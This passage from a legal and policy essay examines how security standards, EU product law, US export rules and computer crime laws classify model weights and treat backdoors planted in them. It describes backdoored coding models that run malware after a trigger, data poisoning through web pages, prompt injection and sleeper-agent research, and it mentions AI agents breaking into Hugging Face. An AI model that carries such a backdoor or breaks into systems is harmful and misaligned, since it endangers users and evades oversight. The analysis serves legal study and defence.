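### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system, and NIST has a project to write overlays for AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST gave it that name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In this project, NIST counts "model weights and configuration settings" among the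 components of a system, alongside training and test data.

An outline from NIST (2026) describes security duties for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail. Organisations would scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system and after any significant change to the model. They would also check how a change affects the model's behaviour, because even a minor one could alter it significantly.

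NIST's list of controls for this overlay includes "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity", which offers the most practical answer for tampering in any of these documents. An organisation that has to protect the integrity of all three doesn't need to decide which category weights belong to.

NIST planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. By 20 October it had announced only the outline and an earlier concept paper, so it's probably behind schedule. NIST also plans an overlay for AI developers that would match the practices in SP 800-218A with controls from the catalogue.

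*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is a second project at a similar stage. It adapts NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. In April 2026, NIST (2026) was still discussing changes for the next draft.

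### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. The standard is based on a British code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. It treats models as assets that a company has to track and protect.

Developers have to publish hashes for the model components they share so that users can check the components. A company has to run its own evaluations before using someone else's released model. If it chooses a poorly documented model, it has to write down why.

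These are good rules for downloaded weights because they don't depend on the file format, but evaluations are unlikely to set off an unknown trigger. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself prove that a company has complied with EU law.

### SL5: weights as secrets

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, is more worried about theft. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND report, means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes American rules for buildings that hold classified information and replaces "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information", meaning the most capable models and related secrets.

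The draft would keep the weights of these models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there. The draft therefore treats code and weights very differently, because it requires checks on code before it enters and prohibits moving weights out.

Each enclave would also have a physical limit on how fast data can flow out. At a hypothetical limit of 1 megabit per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K2.7 Code (595 GB) would take about 55 days, compared with about 80 minutes over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second. The limit would work even if attackers had defeated every other defence, but it would also make it difficult to train one model across several sites.

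Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the integrity of weights as well as their secrecy. Their draft would have companies screen all outside data for poisoning before using it, although they concede that the best available screening wouldn't stop a sophisticated attacker. The draft is preliminary and not binding, and most of it is irrelevant to a model that anyone can download, because the weights are already public.

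### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is binding and covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware products, including components sold separately. It defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code" but doesn't define computer code.

If a company in the EU develops a coding model that turns out to have a backdoor, the way the company supplies the weights determines whether the Act applies.

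The clearest case is a model inside an application. If a company sells a programming assistant with the model built in, the assistant is software and the Act covers the whole product. The company must assess the product's security risks and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must also protect the integrity of stored data and of "commands, programs and configuration", and weights surely fall under one of these. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of the product that a cyber threat can exploit, so a vulnerability doesn't have to be in the code.

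The result is the same if the application sends each request to a model on the company's own servers, because the Act counts that model as part of the product if the application needs it for one of its functions.

Read literally, the Act still leaves a gap. Manufacturers must take care when they build in components from other suppliers, but the Act defines a component as software or hardware. If weights are neither, this duty wouldn't cover a downloaded model, and the bill of materials might not have to list it. Manufacturers would still have a general duty to assess the product's risks, so the gap probably affects paperwork more than security.

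If the company sells only a safetensors file and a JSON configuration, it could argue that the Act doesn't apply because neither contains computer code. The Act's wording supports this, since weights aren't instructions in the ordinary sense. But its purpose supports applying it, because it is meant to cover parts that companies sell separately, and a customer's security depends heavily on the weights. No authority seems to have confirmed either reading.

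Few releases contain only weights. K2.7 Code comes with nine Python scripts and a chat template, so a regulator could reasonably treat the entire download as one software product. It would be odd if a developer could avoid the Act by deleting 208 kB of scripts from a 595 GB download.

A university that openly publishes weights without any commercial activity is outside the Act, whether or not weights are code. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service may be covered, because the Act also applies to free products that a company supplies commercially.

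The Act has lighter rules for some free and open-source software, which it defines as software whose source code is openly shared. A developer who publishes a model's weights but keeps the training code and data secret may not qualify. Licensing debates raise the same question of what counts as a model's source, and here too there seems to be no official answer.

Websites such as Hugging Face don't become suppliers just by hosting other people's files. A manufacturer who builds a free model into a commercial product is responsible for that product's security, even if the model's developer has no duties.

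The European Commission published FAQs on the Act in December 2025 and consulted on draft guidance in March 2026. Both documents mainly cover topics such as remote processing, open-source software and support periods, and neither seems to settle whether weights alone are computer code.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one. If attackers were using the backdoor in the programming assistant, the company would have to report it even if it had no fix ready. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

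### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates "AI systems" and "AI models" and mostly doesn't address whether weights are code or data. According to its introductory text, models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need other components, such as a user interface.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, whose duties don't apply yet, covers high-risk systems such as AI that screens job applicants. It requires their providers to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". This would clearly cover a company that fine-tunes a backdoored model for recruitment. If the company used the model unchanged, the phrase "used in training" would fit less well, but the article also covers model flaws and attempts to exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

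If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential security requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, and the Act's introductory text mentions securing the weights as one way to provide it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

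These rules mainly protect against theft. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers maintain the security measures until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Published weights no longer need to be kept secret, but they still need signatures to protect users from altered copies.

Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who changes another developer's general-purpose model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For the model above, that is 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. A security company that fine-tunes a model to remove a backdoor would use far less, so it could publish the repaired copy without taking on the original developer's duties. Planting a backdoor also takes very little computing power, so the threshold is a poor measure of how much a change matters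 for security.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with compensation after harm occurs, while the laws described so far aim to prevent it. Injured people can claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless if they show that the product was defective and caused the damage. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

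The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and its introductory text lists AI systems as an example. The same text excludes information, such as the contents of e-books and "the mere source code of software".

A 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *VI v Krone*, shows the difference under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and her skin reacted badly. The court decided that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

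Weights are information in some sense, but nobody reads them for advice. An inference engine uses them to produce behaviour, which makes them more like a compiled program than an advice article. A court would therefore probably treat weights sold for use in an AI system as software or part of the software, but no court seems to have decided this.

How weights are classified matters less once someone builds them into a product. Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a child because its vision model has a hidden flaw. The lawnmower is clearly a product, so the family can claim compensation from its manufacturer. They may also be able to claim from the model's developer, because the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is built into a product. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive doesn't require a component to be software or hardware.

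Several rules would help the family if the flaw was a backdoor:

- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage.
- A contract can't exclude liability, so a disclaimer like the one in OpenMDW wouldn't defeat the claim.
- A court can presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

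The manufacturer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A well-hidden backdoor could well qualify, although EU countries can restrict the defence. The proof that some backdoors are undetectable might help a manufacturer, but only if the backdoor was of that kind.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a company whose servers are hacked through a backdoored coding model would have to rely on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer who builds such software into a product is still liable for that product.

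### The US export rule

The clearest official decision that weights are not software came from US export control. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive goods, published a rule on advanced chips and AI models. The rule added certain weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology; software entries have a D instead of an E.

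The export regulations define software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute. They define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. Weights aren't software by these definitions, because they contain no sequence of instructions. "Technology" isn't a perfect fit either, since the term usually describes blueprints and know-how, whereas weights are part of the finished model.

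Classifying weights as technology instead of compiled software could determine whether a company needs a licence before a foreign engineer works on them. American rules generally treat it as an export when a company gives a foreign employee in the United States access to controlled technology or source code, but not when it gives them access to a compiled program, though particular rules can make exceptions.

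The entry covered only unpublished weights of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The model in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would have been well below this threshold, although it is above the European one. The rule also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best model with public weights. BIS was trying to stop secret capabilities from reaching other countries, so it had no reason to control files that anyone could download. The entry applied whether or not the weights contained a backdoor.

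On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Removing an entry from the regulations takes a formal notice, and it's unclear whether BIS has published one for 4E091. In practice, there seems to be no export licence requirement aimed specifically at weights, though sanctions and restrictions on military uses can still apply.

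### The classifications compared

"Unconfirmed" marks a reading that no court or regulator seems to have endorsed.

| Instrument | What weights count as | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines (UK NCSC) | untrusted third-party code when imported | scan and isolate; publish hashes or signatures | voluntary, since 2023 |
| SP 800-218A (Booth and colleagues) | code for storage and testing; configuration data for protection | limit access, scan, test, plan for withdrawal | guidance, since 2024 |
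| Control overlays (NIST) | a system component | check changes, scan, protect integrity | outline only; final versions planned for 2027 |
| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | no settled category | manage the risks of AI components | preliminary draft, voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | part of a model, which is an asset to protect | publish hashes; evaluate models before use | voluntary standard |
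| SL5 (Thiergart and colleagues) | secrets | isolate the weights and limit outgoing data | preliminary draft, voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act: weights in an application | part of a software product | assess risks, repair and report vulnerabilities | reporting since September 2026; most duties from December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: weights sold alone | possibly outside the Act (unconfirmed) | none if outside; otherwise as above | as above |
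| Cyber Resilience Act: weights released openly | outside if non-commercial; may not qualify as open-source software (unconfirmed) | depends on commercial activity | as above |
| AI Act, Article 15 | a pre-trained component | protect high-risk systems from model poisoning | not yet applicable |
| AI Act, Article 55 | part of a general-purpose model | protect the most powerful models from theft and attack | applies since August 2025 |
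| Product Liability Directive | a component when built in; probably software when sold alone (both unconfirmed) | compensate for injury and private losses | products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US export entry 4E091 | technology | obtain a licence to export certain unpublished weights | not enforced since May 2025; formal removal unclear |

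## Does computer crime law cover a backdoor planted in weights?

Unlike product laws, which cover the companies that supply a model, computer crime laws cover the person who planted the backdoor. Most of the main offences apply whether weights are code or data. The exceptions are some of the laws against supplying hacking tools.

### What the main offences cover

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its damage offence, as published on the US government site govinfo, applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. Practically any computer with an internet connection is protected. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of a system, a program, data or information. A felony conviction generally requires another element,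 such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that weights are code, because the statute also lists "information". In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar cite a 2023 ruling that defined the listed items as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". Weights fit that description well. They also cite a judge who suggested in 2008 that "information" here means something technical, like the codes and commands listed next to it. Weights would probably qualify under that reading too, though ordinary sentences on a web page might not.

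The CFAA also has an access offence, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information.

Other laws avoid the problem by defining data broadly. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, counts programs as "computer data" and requires its members to punish people who intentionally alter or damage such data without right. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, defines "electronic data" in almost the same way. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and doesn't seem to have them yet. The UK's Computer Misuse Act punishes unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about whether the act will do so.

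The laws differ more on hacking tools:

| Law | What its tools offence covers | Could the label decide the case? |
|---|---|---|
| US CFAA | passwords and similar access information | no, because weights are outside it either way |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | any article, including "any program or data" in electronic form | no |
| Budapest Convention and UN convention | devices, including programs; passwords and access codes | possibly, if weights aren't a "device" either |
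| EU Directive 2013/40 | computer programs; passwords and access codes | yes |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | computer programs; passwords and security codes | yes |

Suppose someone in Germany sells weights that make a coding agent install malware after a trigger, and the police arrest the seller before any buyer activates the backdoor. The weights haven't damaged a computer yet, so the tools offence is the obvious charge. German courts can't use analogy to extend a criminal offence against a defendant, so the court would have to decide whether weights are a "computer program" in the ordinary sense of the words.

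The defence could argue that the file contains no instructions. The prosecutor could reply that a few weights can encode the same rule as an if-statement. I expect the defence would do better if the seller supplied only safetensors files, and much worse if the download included a malicious script. The same question would come up for a model trained specifically to break into computers, which may be the more likely case. The EU directive sets a minimum, so member states can write a broader offence.

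### Tricking a model and hacking a computer

The early scholarship was about whether fooling a model counts as hacking. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out that hacking laws assume an attacker who breaks into a computer or disables it. They applied the CFAA to five hypothetical cases and concluded that the answer was unclear.

Calo and colleagues compare two hypothetical cases. In the first, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed-limit signs. A prosecutor could say that the founder transmitted "information" to the cars, but the founder didn't bypass any security measure, and the cars' cameras were supposed to look at signs. In the second, a shoplifter wears make-up that fools a shop's facial recognition. They argue that the two cases look very similar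 under the CFAA, so a court that convicted the founder would struggle to explain why wearing make-up is legal.

Court cases support both answers. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court held that a radio signal that jammed an emergency dispatch system counted as a transmission. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he hadn't circumvented any security.

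Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, went through eight kinds of attack. At the time, US appeal courts disagreed about whether someone who broke a website's terms of service had exceeded their authorized access. The paper therefore gave separate answers for a narrow and a broad reading of the access offence. Three of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

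| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling a finished model with a crafted input | no | no | no |
| Poisoning the training data | no | possible | yes |
| Compromising a model as users download it | yes | yes | possible |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database in exchange for money. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his reason.

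It's still unclear what counts as a gate inside an AI system. Ido Kilovaty, a law professor, argues in Lawfare that someone who gets past a model's restrictions with a crafted prompt has accessed it without authorization. Albert and colleagues find that reading plausible but far from certain. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes a gap in the law's coverage, in which an attacker who plants instructions in their own content passes no gate because the agent has permission to read it.

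The unauthorised-access offence also leaves a gap for behavioural backdoors, because the user's own inference engine reads the weights with the user's permission. The damage offence doesn't require access, so it's usually the better charge.

### Four cases under the CFAA

| | Model file that runs malware on loading | Openly published weights with a backdoor | Weights altered in a company's storage | Poisoned text on public web pages |
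|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | yes, once the malware runs | only if the triggered output lets the attacker in | yes for an outsider; an insider may already have it | no |
| **Transmission** | yes | yes, through the download | usually | arguable |
| **Damage** | yes, unless the malware only copies information | doubtful until the trigger causes harm | yes | arguable |
| **Intent** | easy to infer | hard to prove | usually easy to infer | hard to prove |
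| **Lack of authorization** | clear | likely, if the publisher hid the backdoor | clear | arguable |

The malware case is ordinary hacking. The victim agreed to load a model, which isn't consent to a hidden program that takes over the machine. The attacker has no defence even if developers of loading software say that users run untrusted models at their own risk, because that position is about who should fix the software. The charge depends on what the malware does. Courts have generally held that just copying information isn't damage, so a file that only steals passwords fits the access offence better than the damage offence.

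Publishing backdoored weights is harder to classify. In *Pulte Homes*, a case about a union that flooded a company with calls and emails, the court found damage where a transmission "weakens a sound computer system". A model that had a backdoor when the user downloaded it was never sound, and the user's computer still works as well as before. But if the trigger makes an agent download and run a malicious script, the script can damage the computer in the usual way.

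A model that writes exploitable code falls in between. A prosecutor could argue that the backdoor impaired the user's software, but the code was flawed from the moment the model wrote it. If the attacker later uses the flaw to break in, that break-in is a straightforward offence.

The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor could act before anyone triggers the backdoor. Britain's tools offence fits an untriggered backdoor better, because it applies as soon as someone supplies the weights intending them to be used in a computer crime. Its maximum sentence is two years, though, compared with ten for impairing a computer.

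Proving intent may be the biggest obstacle. The publisher can say that the backdoor came from poisoned data they didn't know about, or that the model learned the trigger by accident. Albert and colleagues raise a similar problem with language models, which can develop behaviour that nobody intended. Records of the fine-tuning run, or a download address that belongs to the publisher, would be much better evidence of intent than the weights.

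The third case, in which someone alters weights in a company's storage, is the clearest for a behavioural backdoor, because the company had a sound model and the attacker changed it. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) treats a similar attack, altering a model while someone downloads it, as a straightforward violation. Even a tiny edit that leaves the model's test scores unchanged can qualify, because the offence covers any impairment to integrity. The European offences also cover this case, since the attacker altered data without right, although the EU directive lets countries exclude minor cases.

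An employee could also plant a backdoor using valid credentials. After *Van Buren*, the access offence may not apply to an engineer whose job includes editing the weight files. The damage offence still would, because permission to edit a model doesn't include permission to sabotage it. That offence requires a transmission, and the engineer's lawyer might argue that there wasn't one. One appeal court doubted that typing on a computer's keyboard should count, but uploading a new weight file to a server should satisfy almost any court.

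### Poisoned web pages

An attacker who puts poisoned text on their own website never enters the developer's computers. The developer's crawler, the program that collects pages for training, fetches the text.

Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that poisoning a model is likely a damage offence, but their example was a service that retrains on whatever its users send. Those users transmit data directly to the model's operator, whereas someone who publishes a web page may not know which companies, if any, will collect it.

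Whether the page causes damage is also debatable. If a company adds the page to the training data of an existing model, the model gets worse and the *Pulte Homes* definition fits. If the company trains a new model from scratch, there was no earlier, sound version to damage. A prosecutor could argue instead that the page corrupted the dataset or the training system.

In their 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues consider an experiment in which researchers poisoned a medical dataset, changing the recommended doses for a tenth of the patients by 359%. They call a CFAA violation plausible, with the poisoned examples counting as the "code". They are less sure about open-ended systems such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and had to be shut down within 24 hours. It's hard to say when an ordinary message to such a system becomes malicious, or when the system is damaged.

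In a similar example from Calo and colleagues, a start-up invites the public to rate how risky various activities are, then uses the ratings to train a credit-scoring model. Some teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers may have planted a backdoor, or they may just have played by the start-up's badly designed rules, like the gambler in *Kane*.

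The British case *DPP v Lennon* (2006) is a useful precedent for the prosecutor. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary emails but not to emails sent to disrupt it. A developer could similarly say that it agreed to collect ordinary pages, not ones planted to corrupt its model. The comparison isn't perfect, because Lennon sent the emails to the server himself, whereas the developer collects the pages itself.

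A broad rule would also cover people with better motives. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter pictures on their own websites so that the pictures harm image generators trained on them. The artists intend the harm, but they own the pictures and never asked anyone to collect them. Courts would need a way to distinguish these artists from someone who plants a malicious command, and the CFAA's definition of damage doesn't provide one. An attacker who breaks into someone else's website to add the poisoned text is much easier to convict, at least for the break-in.

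### Prosecutions and lawsuits

No prosecution over a behavioural backdoor is widely known, which is unsurprising because no attack on real victims is well documented either. The closest public case may be a civil suit that the Chinese technology company ByteDance filed in 2024 against a former intern, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for alleged sabotage of its model training. The allegations concerned tampering with code and other unauthorized changes, so the case wouldn't settle how the law treats weights.

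Companies that run models could also face claims. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warned that a company could be liable under the CFAA's provision on recklessly causing damage if it deliberately disables a model's safety guardrails while leaving the model connected to outside networks. Victims may also be able to sue under the CFAA.

This provision still requires intentional access without authorization. That would be hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent had a backdoor, though a company that kept running the agent after a public warning would have a weaker defence.

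### Researchers who plant backdoors

Calo and colleagues note that the CFAA has no exception for research, but most backdoor experiments don't need one. A researcher who trains a backdoored model on their own computer, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents, damages nobody else's system. Publishing the model is also low-risk if the triggered behaviour is harmless and the description clearly states that the model has a backdoor.

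Secret tests on other people are riskier. People could have downloaded PoisonGPT without knowing that researchers had altered it. Its false answers would probably not count as damage, but a hidden download command could have if the model had contained one. It is safer to ask the site first, as Digregorio and colleagues did for their scanner test. Planting poisoned pages on the live web would be hardest to justify, because the researcher can't get consent from every company that might collect the pages and can't remove the text from a model afterwards.

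The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. Albert and colleagues warn that this departmental policy could change at any time and doesn't stop companies from suing. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI said the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

In March 2024, a group of 23 AI experts proposed legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others signed a letter in support. A company can offer the legal protection, known as a safe harbour, by promising not to sue researchers who follow its rules. The promise covers only that company's systems, so it wouldn't protect a researcher whose backdoored model ended up on someone else's computer.

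European law gives researchers some protection from the tools offences. The Budapest Convention excludes tools for authorised testing, and Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that section 202c doesn't cover ordinary security tools just because criminals can use them too. The German justice ministry drafted a wider exemption for security research in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

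Britain is also planning to reform its Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. In May 2026, the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the plans also include new police powers, such as a "Cyber Crime Risk Order".

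The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that people briefed on the proposals thought the defence was too narrow to help most researchers. The bill doesn't seem to have become law yet. Even a broader defence might not cover backdoor experiments on other people's systems, because Jarvis described a defence for finding and reporting flaws, and these researchers create them.
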